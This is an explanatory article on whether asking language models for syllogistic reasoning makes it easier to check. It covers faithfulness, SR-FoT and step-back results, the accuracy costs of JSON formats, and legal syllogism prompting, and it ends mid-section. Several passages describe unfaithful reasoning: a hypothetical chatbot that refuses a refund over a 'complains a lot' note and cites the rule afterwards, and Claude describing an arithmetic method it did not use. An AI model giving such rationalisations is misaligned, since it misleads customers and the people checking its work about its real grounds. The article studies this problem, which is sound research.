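# Asking language models to state their rule, facts and conclusion separately: does it make their reasoning easier to check?

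## What is a model asked for when it is asked for a syllogism?

A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. For example, all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal. People who ask a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, for a syllogism usually want its answer in three separate parts: a general rule (the major premise), a statement that the case at hand falls under the rule (the minor premise), and the conclusion. The format suits legal questions because a court applies a statute to the facts of a case, but it also suits questions about a medical guideline or a shop's returns policy.

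Asking a model for a syllogism is a special case of asking for a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. When asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes out Pythagoras' theorem, gets 13 for the third side and adds the three sides to get 30. In longer problems, the text can mix rules, facts, guesses and corrections. A syllogism sorts this material into a rule, facts and a conclusion, which should make it easier to see what there is to check.

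### Aristotle's syllogism and the looser modern one

*SR-FoT* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompting method built around the syllogism. Its instruction to the model describes a major premise as "a general statement or a universal truth". In the paper, the minor premise is a specific statement that ties a particular instance to the category in the major premise. The model has to supply a rule and a case, but the prompts don't require a particular logical form.

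Aristotle used the word *sullogismos* even more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Logic*, he applied it to any argument in which something new follows necessarily from what one has supposed, so the entry translates it as "deduction". But the theory that made him famous deals with a much narrower kind of argument. The premises and conclusion each take one of four forms: all S are P, no S are P, some S are P, or some S are not P. The predicate of the conclusion is the major term and its subject is the minor term. The middle term appears in both premises but not in the conclusion.

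In this scheme the major premise is the premise that contains the major term, and it need not be general. "Some pets are snakes; all pets are animals; so some animals are snakes" is a valid syllogism whose major premise concerns only some pets. Language-model researchers sometimes use this strict version. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF*, generated training problems from 15 valid Aristotelian patterns and filled them with Greek letters and invented nouns so that a model could not rely on common knowledge. They still illustrate the idea with Socrates, although "Socrates is a man" concerns one individual and is not, as it stands, any of the four forms. Rule-plus-case arguments nearly always have a premise about an individual, which does little harm, since one can treat Socrates as a class with a single member.

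### A refund

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for money back, and the reply has three lines:

> Items returned after 30 days are not refunded.
> This item came back on day 34.
> So there is no refund for this item.

The refund argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. A valid argument can still have false premises, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, so the refund argument is sound only if the shop really has this rule and the item came back on day 34.

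Now change the first line and leave the others alone:

> Items returned within 30 days are refunded.
> This item came back on day 34.
> So there is no refund for this item.

The conclusion no longer follows, though it may well be correct and many readers would accept it. The new rule covers items returned on time but not late ones. If the shop also refunds faulty goods whenever they are returned, and this item is a kettle that never worked, then both premises are true and the conclusion is false. One such case shows that an argument is invalid, and Aristotle used the same method. The flaw may be easier to see in an argument of the same form: all dogs are mammals, no cats are dogs, so no cats are mammals.

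Adding the word "only" to the rule makes the argument valid again. "Only items returned within 30 days are refunded" excludes all late returns, including faulty kettles.

Readers tend to supply the "only" themselves because they expect shops to work that way. Arguments often rely on unstated premises like this, and most are harmless. Even the valid version assumes that 34 is more than 30 and that the customer and the shop count days from the same date. No one could state every premise, and people disagree about how many to include. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of methods for grading model reasoning, mentions the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which annotators marked as a necessary step in one dataset but not in another.

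The "only" differs from the arithmetic, though, because the customer's claim depends on it. A checker who charitably fills it in has approved the one point in dispute. Checkers are most likely to do this when the conclusion already sounds right, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Spotting the gap doesn't settle the claim in the customer's favour, either. An invalid argument can have a true conclusion, and the shop may in fact refuse all late returns, even though the chatbot's argument doesn't show that it does.

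### Four questions for a checker

The example yields four questions that one can ask of any answer in this format:

1. Is the rule true, or in force?
2. Are the facts right?
3. Does the conclusion follow?
4. Did these premises produce the answer?

A checker can read the shop's terms and conditions to find out whether the rule is in force, and compare the facts with a receipt and a returns log. Whether the conclusion follows depends only on the wording of the three lines. If someone translates them into a formal language, a solver (a program that determines by fixed rules whether formal statements imply or contradict one another) can check that part. The checker doesn't need to know anything about what wrote the argument, and the results would be the same if a shop assistant had typed the three lines.

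*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a grid similar to these checks. It records whether all the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows.

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

The researchers had a second language model sort each piece of reasoning by answering yes or no on each point. The refund argument without its "only" belongs under non-entailment, assuming the shop's rule and the date are as stated. The labels suit the original experiment, in which the researchers had pushed models towards wrong answers by intervening on their internal workings. Elsewhere "confabulation" can be too strong, because a chatbot that cites last year's refund rule gets the same label as one that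 makes a rule up. The grid also combines the rule and the facts, which the syllogism format separates, and in a shop or a court different people may be responsible for each.

An argument can be valid and have true premises even if those premises didn't produce the answer. Suppose two chatbots return the valid refund argument in identical words. The first refused the refund because of the 30-day rule and the dates. The second refused it because of a note in the customer's file, "complains a lot", and added the rule afterwards as a justification. Readers can't detect this difference from the text. The second chatbot's argument is a rationalisation, which is stated reasoning composed to support an answer reached on other grounds. The next customer with such a note might be refused a refund even for a return on day 12, which the rule allows.

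### Plausible and faithful

The standard terms for this difference, plausible and faithful, come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. In their example of the danger, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

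Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help users make better decisions. A system could highlight random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. The same could happen with syllogisms. If a model tends to write tidier premises when its answer is correct, the premises help a checker whether or not the model used them.

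This position is somewhat stricter than the evidence requires. Reading an explanation can sometimes give grounds to doubt it, even if it cannot confirm it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that works out a triangle's third side as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right perimeter. A reader can see that the written steps, taken literally, do not lead to that answer. The equivalent in a syllogism is an answer that disagrees with what the model's own premises imply. But an argument that is consistent can still be a rationalisation, as the chatbot's was.

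A faithful argument isn't necessarily a good one either. A chatbot might go from "items returned within 30 days are refunded" to "no refund" by the faulty step described above, and write down exactly that. Its argument would be faithful but invalid. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two properties because reasoning can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. (The paper calls reasoning "valid" when its steps are correct and consistent with one another, which is broader than the logician's sense.) Barez and colleagues separate them less clearly. They list four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: the steps make a difference to the answer, the answer depends on the steps, the steps include every critical cause, and the reasoning meets the standards of good reasoning. They concede that the last is not strictly required, since a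 model can itself reason badly, but then describe all four as jointly necessary.

The condition that an explanation include every cause is also open to dispute. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers have been too quick to call reasoning unfaithful when it merely leaves something out, because any short account of a huge computation has to. Since a syllogism is a very short account, it seems fair to require that both premises contributed to the conclusion, but too much to require that nothing else did, though an unstated "complains a lot" is clearly the wrong sort of omission. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves wanted a graded notion of faithfulness, so that people could call an explanation faithful enough for a given use.

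Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 217 of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning is a true account of the model's computation. They also discuss a legal method that has models reason through a syllogism before predicting a judgment. Its outputs were supposed to be more explainable, partly because they were more structured. The structure does make the rule, the facts and the inference easier to check, but it gives no assurance that the model's answer came from them.

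### Why a model can write a good argument and not use it

A language model computes each new token from all the text in front of it. When it writes the conclusion, that text includes the two premises, the question and everything else in the prompt, such as the customer's tone, a hint about the expected answer or the note in the file. The model can draw on any of it, and the format doesn't force it to derive the conclusion from the premises. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) diagrams the possible causal links between the instruction, the reasoning and the answer. In a "causal chain", the instruction leads to the reasoning, and the reasoning alone leads to the answer. In a "common cause", the instruction leads to both, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer, so any agreement between them comes from their shared origin. In a "full connection",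 the answer depends on both the instruction and the reasoning. A model's design permits any of these, and the same model may behave differently from one task to the next.

Splitting the work into stages does not remove the difficulty by itself. Wan and colleagues withhold most of the earlier working from the model at the last step, but the final prompt still contains the original question alongside the two premises. In multiple-choice tasks, the model also sees the answer options in the first stage, before it has written any premise. The order of a reply matters too, because premises written after the conclusion cannot have affected it.

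Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which the company's model Claude gave a correct method that it had not used. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path in its internal computation estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. This case is limited evidence about syllogisms, because Claude gave its account after the answer, whereas premises written before a conclusion could at least influence it. The paper also reports a case in which Claude's written steps were faithful. Claude wrote that it had computed the square root of 64 on the way to the square root of 0.64, and the researchers could see it doing so.

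Whether written reasoning helps produce the answer probably depends on how hard the problem is. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a problem with many dependent steps may be out of reach unless the model writes down partial results and builds on them. Comparing 34 with 30 in the refund argument doesn't require written steps, and many syllogisms are about as short. Barez and colleagues accept that written steps may be necessary on hard tasks, and recommend that researchers assess faithfulness task by task.

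That assessment has to be indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that no one can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers use proxies, whose results can differ between tasks and models. For a syllogism, the most direct proxy is an intervention test. The researcher changes a stated premise, keeps the question fixed and checks whether the answer changes as the new premise requires.

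## How are models made to state the three parts, and does it change their accuracy?

The simplest way to make a model state its rule, facts and conclusion separately is to ask for all three in a single prompt, usually with an example or two to imitate. A developer can also ask for each part in a separate prompt and choose what the model sees each time. A third option is to require a reply with named fields, typically in JSON, a plain-text notation that programs can read. The refund answer would then have fields called "rule", "facts" and "conclusion", and the shop's software could compare the facts with the returns log.

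Many systems mix these methods, and not every part has to come from the model. In law, *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (2025) prompts a model to work through all three parts. The SyLeR system of *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) retrieves statutes and precedents for the rule, or major premise. Other systems pass the premises to a solver, which works out the conclusion.

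### Asking for the principle first

An earlier method prompts models for only the general principle. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Take a Step Back*, had models answer a broader question before the user's question. In one example, the user asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas when its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. The model first names the ideal gas law, then uses it to work out that the pressure falls to a quarter of its original value.

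With PaLM-2L, a Google model, this "step-back prompting" raised accuracy on high-school physics questions from 66.4% to 73.2%, while telling the model to think step by step gave 65%. The stronger GPT-4 improved more, from 69.4% to 84.5%, but telling it to think step by step helped nearly as much, giving 82.9%. In chemistry, GPT-4's scores with the two methods were within half a point of each other.

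The broader question doesn't always produce a rule. To find out which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954, the model first generates a question about her education history, and the answer is a longer list of facts, which is useful but isn't a rule. The method also doesn't require a separate statement that the case falls under the rule.

Zheng and colleagues found that one worked example was enough to teach the model to state principles, and more examples did not help. When they sorted the remaining physics mistakes, over 90% arose after the model had stated its principle, mostly in reasoning and arithmetic. A checker would therefore gain little from looking at the rule in these problems. That may not be true of rules such as a shop's refund policy, which are less familiar than the small stock of well-known laws in school physics.

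### The five stages of SR-FoT

SR-FoT, the syllogistic method of Wan and colleagues, splits the work into five prompts. The table shows what the model can see at each stage, apart from the instructions and worked examples. "Context" means material supplied with the question, such as a passage to read.

| Stage | The model writes | Original question | Context | Earlier output in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
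| 1 | An explanation of the question | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2 | The major premise | Yes | Yes | The explanation |
| 3 | A question whose answer will be the minor premise | Yes | Yes | The major premise |
| 4 | The minor premise | No | Yes | The minor-premise question |
| 5 | The answer | Yes | No | Both premises |

In the first stage, the model explains what the question means and finds the relevant information in the context. The prompt forbids it to answer yet. The model then proposes a general rule. According to the prompt, the rule "must be found or supported in the context", although elsewhere the paper also allows rules from the model's own knowledge. A checker can look for a context-based rule in the context, but needs an outside source to check one from the model's knowledge.

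The next two stages produce the minor premise. The model writes a question about what it needs to know about the case to apply the rule, then answers it step by step without seeing the original question. Wan and colleagues hide the original question because they think surplus information distracts the model. Hiding it might also give the model less opportunity to bend the facts towards a preferred answer. How much less depends on the minor-premise question, which the model wrote while it could still see everything.

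The last prompt leaves out the context, so if the minor premise omits a relevant fact, the model can't go back to the passage for it.

### Accuracy

Wan and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions. ScienceQA has multiple-choice school science questions, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several pieces of background knowledge, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers with ordinary chain of thought, then with SR-FoT.

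| Model | ScienceQA | StrategyQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 86.9 → 87.4 | 91.3 → 92.1 | 79.4 → 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 88.6 → 91.8 | 91.8 → 93.2 | 86.0 → 87.3 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 87.1 → 88.7 | 91.0 → 91.9 | 83.0 → 84.6 |

SR-FoT scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. Some of the gains are too small to mean much individually. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo's half-point gain on ScienceQA amounts to 11 questions out of 2,224, and a different sample of questions could easily have reversed it. But chance is unlikely to explain gains in all nine comparisons.

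The biggest gain, 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V2 on ScienceQA, is probably overstated. SR-FoT scores 91.4% on questions for grades 1 to 6 and 89.9% on those for grades 7 to 12, so its overall score must lie between the two and cannot be the reported 91.8%. Judging from the chain-of-thought scores, a little under three fifths of the questions come from the lower grades. With that mix, SR-FoT would score about 90.8%, still a gain of roughly 2 points.

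SR-FoT also uses five calls to the model where chain of thought uses one, so the extra writing could account for part of its lead. Another way to use more computation is to sample ten chains of thought and take the most common answer. SR-FoT beat this voting method in five of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. On ScienceQA with DeepSeek-V2, ten chains scored 88.6%, the same as one, so more computation alone did not improve accuracy there. In the other comparisons, SR-FoT has no clear advantage over voting, though it needs fewer calls.

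The researchers then removed parts of the method, again with DeepSeek-V2 on ScienceQA. Leaving out the major premise lowered the score by only 0.9 points, to 90.9%. That is about 20 questions, and a single run can't distinguish it from no loss at all. Leaving out the explanation cost 1.4 points, and writing the minor premise directly, with no question to prompt it, cost 2.4. (Some of these averages also look about a point too high against the breakdown by grade, so the differences are approximate.)

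Dropping the rule lowered accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the model could usually apply a principle without writing it down. A written rule still helps a checker, who would otherwise have to guess which principle the model applied. But if accuracy hardly depends on the written rule, the model's answer may not depend on it either.

Two further results are uncertain because the paper's tables contradict each other. One table gives 87.7% for the version with no minor premise and 89.8% for the version that asks for everything in one stage. Another table swaps the two figures. The paper's text describes a significant drop when the model supplies both premises directly, which fits the second table better.

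Which reading is right matters to anyone planning to use a single prompt. Ordinary chain of thought scored 88.6%, so a one-prompt syllogism is slightly better than that on one reading and slightly worse on the other. The figure for the missing minor premise is less interesting because the final prompt has no context, so removing the minor premise would also remove the facts, unless the researchers put the context back for that test.

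The case for hiding information at each stage is even weaker. On StrategyQA, letting the model see the original question in stage 4 reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 92.7% (11 of 2,290 questions), and hiding the context in stage 3 reduced it to 92.4% (18 questions).

### Is the reasoning itself better?

A right answer can come from bad reasoning, so Wan and colleagues also checked GPT-3.5-turbo's arguments by hand in 50 random cases from each dataset. They called an argument rigorous if every step was correct, followed from the previous one, and contradicted neither the facts nor the rest of the argument. On ScienceQA, 41 SR-FoT arguments were rigorous, compared with 38 chain-of-thought arguments. The counts were 46 and 44 on StrategyQA, and 48 and 40 on BoolQ.

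Fifty cases are far too few to establish the first two differences. If the methods were equally rigorous, gaps of two or three cases would still appear more than half the time. The BoolQ gap is stronger evidence of a difference, since chance would produce a gap that size only about 3% of the time, or about 8% after allowing for three comparisons.

The BoolQ result is also the oddest. SR-FoT answered 81.7% of BoolQ questions correctly with this model, so a random 50 cases should include about nine wrong answers. An argument that ends in a wrong answer should contain at least one incorrect step, yet the graders failed only two of the 50. Only about three in a thousand random samples of that size would contain two or fewer wrong answers. Perhaps the answer key has errors, or the graders were lenient with tidy arguments. The description of the check doesn't mention blinding or a second grader,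 and blinding would have been difficult because a labelled major premise reveals which method produced the text. The hand check is therefore weak evidence that syllogisms make reasoning more rigorous. It gives no evidence on whether they make errors easier to find, because the researchers didn't measure how long the graders took or what they missed.

The same researchers examined 50 wrong answers from each of three datasets and identified the stage where each went wrong. They attributed 38 of the 150 errors to the major premise, 23 to the minor-premise question, 48 to the minor premise and 41 to the final reasoning. Nearly half the errors on ScienceQA were in the minor premise, while the final step was the most common source of error on StrategyQA and BoolQ.

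This pattern differs greatly from the one in step-back prompting, where the stated principle was rarely at fault. The two counts don't contradict each other, because the models and questions differ, but a checker can't assume that the rule is correct. A checker also can't assume that good premises lead to a good answer, because in 41 cases the model had them and still got the last step wrong. Sorting errors by stage takes some judgement, since a poor rule tends to lead to a poor question about the facts.

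### Which word does not rhyme?

In one example, which Wan and colleagues chose to show the method at its best, the model had to pick the word that does not rhyme from "bib", "job" and "sob". With chain of thought, it wrote that "bib" and "sob" end in the same "b" sound, that "job" ends differently, and that the answer is therefore "job". With SR-FoT, it gave the right answer, "bib".

The major premise was that rhyming words have similar ending sounds, typically the vowel and consonant sounds of the final syllable. The model then wrote a question asking which word has a different ending sound from the others. This is almost the original question, with "does not rhyme" replaced by its definition. The answer, that "bib" has a different ending sound, was the minor premise, and the conclusion followed.

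The only difficult step in this problem is comparing the sounds, and the syllogism leaves it out. All three words end in "b", so the minor premise will seem false to a reader who takes "ending sound" to mean the last consonant. A reader who includes the vowel still has to say the words aloud to compare them. A more useful minor premise would have been that "job" and "sob" both end in "-ob" while "bib" ends in "-ib".

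The chain of thought was wrong, but its mistake is easy to find. It grouped "bib" and "sob" because of their final "b", then called the final "b" of "job" a different sound. If SR-FoT had written "job" in its minor premise, the argument would have looked just as tidy, and nothing in it would have shown where the error came from. The stage 4 prompt told the model to think step by step, so asking for the working isn't enough if the minor premise passed on leaves it out.

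Hiding the original question didn't help here either, because the model had just written a near copy of it. The same thing could happen with the refund. If the rule is that the shop refunds eligible items and the minor premise is that this item isn't eligible, the reply has all three parts in the right order, but it doesn't state what makes an item eligible or why this one isn't, which is what a customer might dispute.

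### What a fixed format costs

SR-FoT lets the model write freely within each part. Required fields are more restrictive, and researchers have disagreed about whether they make models reason worse. SR-FoT was also tested on models that are several generations old, so results from 2026 are a better guide to what a developer would find now.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON and three other formats, using questions from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Across 144 comparisons on six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accuracy fell significantly in 72 and rose significantly in four. The forms in the paper's published examples had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer.

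A developer can ask a model for a format, and can also enforce it by blocking any token that would break the format's grammar. Lee and colleagues found that most of the loss in accuracy came from the request. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect, 36 showed one with the request alone.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite. On 200 grade-school arithmetic problems, requesting JSON reduced the accuracy of three open models little or not at all, while enforcing a grammar reduced it by anywhere from 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B to 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. *The Format Tax* also tested Qwen3-8B, and there a request for JSON lowered its score in competition mathematics by about 9 points. The results may differ because the arithmetic was too easy for the request to matter.

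The loss of accuracy seems to come partly from brevity. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions. Right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. Syllogisms are short by design, so a model that goes straight to its three lines could lose accuracy in the same way.

Newer closed models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, and asking for JSON raised GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on logic puzzles by 13.5 points. The researchers read a sample of the improved answers and concluded that the template had led to better reasoning. But when the grammar forced GPT-5.4 nano to write its mathematics in XML, accuracy fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with promises to solve the problem.

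### Difficulty and the size of the form

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the loss of accuracy depends on how close a task comes to the limit of what the model can do. His main experiment used 100 of the hardest problems in a competition mathematics dataset and a large JSON form. Besides the solution and answer, the form had fields for details such as a difficulty estimate, potential pitfalls and an alternative method of verification.

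All this makes the prompt long, which might confuse a model even without any JSON. So Fan added a control prompt that asked for the same information in ordinary prose. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Short chain-of-thought prompt | Detailed prose | Large JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
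| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Asking for JSON lowered Haiku's accuracy by 28 points on top of the drop from the extra questions, mostly because Haiku ran out of tokens. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, and Haiku hit that limit on 49% of the JSON answers. With four times the limit, it scored 84.0%, higher than it had with the prose prompt under the original limit. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's argument, because it never hit the limit and gained only about two points when the limit was raised.

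Smaller forms did far less harm. With a reasoning field and an answer field, none of Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored more than about four points below chain of thought. With a field for the approach and a list of steps, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 59.0% to 47.1%, while the other two stayed within about two points. A form for a rule, facts and a conclusion is closer to these smaller forms than to the large one. But with only an answer field, GPT-4o fell from 56.3% to 17.0% because the form left no room for reasoning.

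The effect also depends on the subject. The large form raised Haiku's score by 15 points on 100 law questions and lowered it by 13 points on 100 physics questions. Fan suggests that law questions benefit from going through the options one at a time, whereas physics questions need a continuous derivation. The law result is encouraging for syllogisms, which are meant for applying rules to cases, but each figure comes from a single run.

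The evidence that the large form doesn't reduce Sonnet's accuracy is weaker than it looks. When Fan repeated the large-form test later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the earlier batch, while its results with the other prompts held steady. He attributes the drop to a change in how the company was serving the model. But if that change affects only the large form, then the large form now reduces accuracy for anyone using the new version.

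He also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved 96.2% with chain of thought and 91.0% with JSON. Opus got ten problems right only with chain of thought and three right only with JSON, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Accuracy fell by a similar 4 points on a set of graduate science questions. Together, the two sets pass the usual threshold for significance, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the results. With Opus's extended thinking switched on, which lets it reason at length before replying, the AIME gap shrank from seven problems to about three. Strong models may lose a little accuracy on very hard questions when they answer in JSON, but these results don't establish that they do.

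Fan contrasts his results with those of *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, a causal study by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They varied the instructions and the format independently and tested whether each changed GPT-4o's answers. The format had no significant effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of eight tasks and three formats, each judged at two significance thresholds. Two of the 24 showed an effect at the stricter threshold and three did at the looser one, which is about what chance would produce if format never mattered. But failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. On one task JSON raised accuracy from 25% to 33%, which counted as no effect because the evidence was too weak. Yuan and colleagues also used only a reasoning field and an answer field, and GPT-4o was already above 94% on three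 of the eight tasks. Their result fits well with Fan's, in which GPT-4o lost no accuracy with the same two fields but lost 12 points with the large form.

Results from more recent models mostly confirm that a sensible form does little harm to accuracy. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 2,160 reasoning tasks with three sets of output requirements. Accuracy was 92.1% with the original requirements, 95.8% with explicit JSON instructions and 97.0% when the model also had to supply evidence. *Prove What You Can* (2026) used a more elaborate form for logic problems, but started each derivation and verdict with a free-text reasoning field so that the model would reason first. Its structured answers were at least as accurate as chain of thought, to within a tenth of a point.

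None of these experiments used a form with a rule, facts and a conclusion. Such a form dictates what the model must write about as well as the layout, and some questions don't depend on a general rule. Judging by the closest comparisons, a current model should lose little accuracy by filling in three short fields, provided it has space to reason first.

That space makes it harder to tell where the answer came from. Lee and colleagues and Fan both recommend letting the model reason freely and putting the result into the required format afterwards. This worked well in their tests. On Fan's problems, GPT-4o-mini went from 37% to 57%, close to its 60% with chain of thought. But the syllogism then summarizes an answer the model already has, and it may leave out something the free reasoning relied on.

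## What has legal reasoning shown about the format?

Researchers have tested the syllogism format mainly on law because legal decisions already have its three parts. The statute is the major premise, the facts of the case are the minor premise and the judgment is the conclusion. *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* traces this pattern to Ulpian, a Roman jurist. Courts also publish their judgments, so researchers can compare a model's decisions with thousands of real ones, and anyone can look up the statute a model cites.

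A checker who finds the cited law still has to check whether it applies. In an example from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), someone wants to appeal a US federal civil judgment against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days. The model cites a genuine rule with a 30-day limit but is wrong, because another paragraph of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A checker who only confirmed that the 30-day rule exists would miss the mistake. Someone could make the same mistake with a shop's returns policy if the clause on faulty goods is on another page.

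### IRAC

Law schools have long taught a four-part version of the syllogism called IRAC, which stands for issue, rule, application and conclusion. In the refund example, the issue is whether the customer should get a refund, and the rule is the 30-day limit. The application compares the limit with the return on day 34, and the conclusion is that the customer does not get one.

The application step can include an argument, whereas a minor premise is usually a single statement. This matters when people disagree about whether the facts fall under the rule. If a shop refunds only unused goods and a customer has boiled a kettle once to test it, "this kettle is used" can serve as the minor premise, but it states the disputed point without defending it.

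Developers of legal benchmarks have adapted IRAC in different ways. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) replaces the conclusion with proposed remedies, since human rights lawyers seldom finish with a verdict of guilty or not guilty. *PILOT-Bench* (2026), a set of patent tasks, leaves out the application step because models only have to choose from fixed categories. According to the survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), IRAC suits common law countries, such as the United States, better than civil law countries.

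### Legal syllogism prompting

An early test of the format, *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023), used criminal cases from China, which has a civil law tradition. Its short prompt defines the parts of a legal syllogism as the article of law, the facts and the judgment, then gives the facts of a case and ends with "Let us use legal syllogism to think and output the judgment". The prompt contains no worked examples or statutes, so the model has to recall the law from its training.

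The task was to name the charge. When Jiang and Yang simply asked for a judgment in a test set of about 35,000 cases, the model was right only about 30% of the time. Most of its mistakes were inaccurate names, such as "drunk driving" for what Chinese law calls "dangerous driving". Jiang and Yang therefore chose eight common charges that they judged the model already handled well, including theft, fraud and robbery, and sampled 100 cases of each. The table shows the percentage of charges that two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 named correctly.

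| Prompt | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment only | 64.5 | 13.1 |
| "Let us think step by step" | 58.8 | 49.3 |
| Legal syllogism | 68.5 | 40.4 |

With the newer model, the syllogism prompt got 78 more cases right than the step-by-step prompt, a gap far too large to be chance. Its lead over asking for the judgment alone was only 32 cases, and much of that came from property damage, where accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. The paper describes the syllogism as better for all eight charges, but its own table has an exception. On intentional injury, the syllogism scored 91% and the plain request 94%. (The accuracies for individual charges also average to slightly different totals, though in the same order.)

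The older model did better with step-by-step prompting than with the syllogism, but that result is hard to interpret. The model tended to write hundreds of irrelevant tokens about evidence, appeals and court staff, and could run out of space before it named a charge. Jiang and Yang marked all the model's scores as unreliable. Both models are several generations out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

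Even for the newer model, the format may not explain all of the improvement, because the syllogism prompt also required the answer to come from an article of law, while the step-by-step prompt didn't mention the law. In one theft case, the step-by-step answer listed the theft, the thief's surrender to the police and the victim's forgiveness, then gave the crime as "theft and surrender". In a fraud case, the step-by-step answer treated three acts in a single scheme as three separate crimes. The syllogism answers began with the legal definition of a crime and mentioned only the facts that fitted it. A fairer comparison would have included an instruction to apply the criminal code in both prompts.

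The narrower selection of facts also has a drawback. A reader who saw only the syllogism wouldn't know about the surrender or the forgiveness, which don't affect which crime the defendant committed but may well affect the sentence.

### The wrong article and the right verdict

In one of the robbery cases, the model's major premise cited Article 266 of China's Criminal Law as the article on robbery. Article 266 covers fraud, and robbery is in Article 263. The model still correctly concluded that the defendant had committed robbery.

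The format helped here by stating the false premise openly, so that a checker could look up Article 266 and see that it was the wrong article. This check would not show whether the verdict was wrong. The mistake also suggests that the article number had little effect on the answer. The model may have relied on a correct idea of what robbery is, or recognised a robbery from the facts, and added the number because legal writing usually has one.

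In a case of negligent injury, the model wrote another false premise, the rule that negligently causing serious injury "constitutes intentional injury", and got the charge wrong. The false rule may have caused the error, or the model may have settled on intentional injury first and then written a rule to support it.

Jiang and Yang did not prioritize accurate article numbers, and suggested that a later step could correct them from an outside source. This would make the citations more reliable, but if the model hadn't used the number to reach its verdict, the correction would only make the written argument look better.

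### Judging each part

Jiang and Yang scored only the charge. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Syllogistic Reasoning for Legal Judgment Analysis*, also scored the steps that lead to it. For the major premise, the model searches a library of statutes. It describes the law it expects to need, retrieves matching articles and decides whether they cover the facts, with up to three rounds of searching. For the minor premise, it fills in four elements of a crime from Chinese legal theory:

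- the subject, meaning the person who bears criminal responsibility
- the subjective element, which is intent or negligence
- the object, meaning the social relationship that the law protects and the crime harmed
- the objective elements, which are the time, place, act and result

The model then explains which articles apply and gives the charge and sentence. In one example, a man runs up 18,060 yuan on a credit card and refuses to repay it. The protected object is the bank's property, and the man's refusal to repay is evidence of intent. These details are much more informative than a minor premise that only repeats that he committed credit card fraud.

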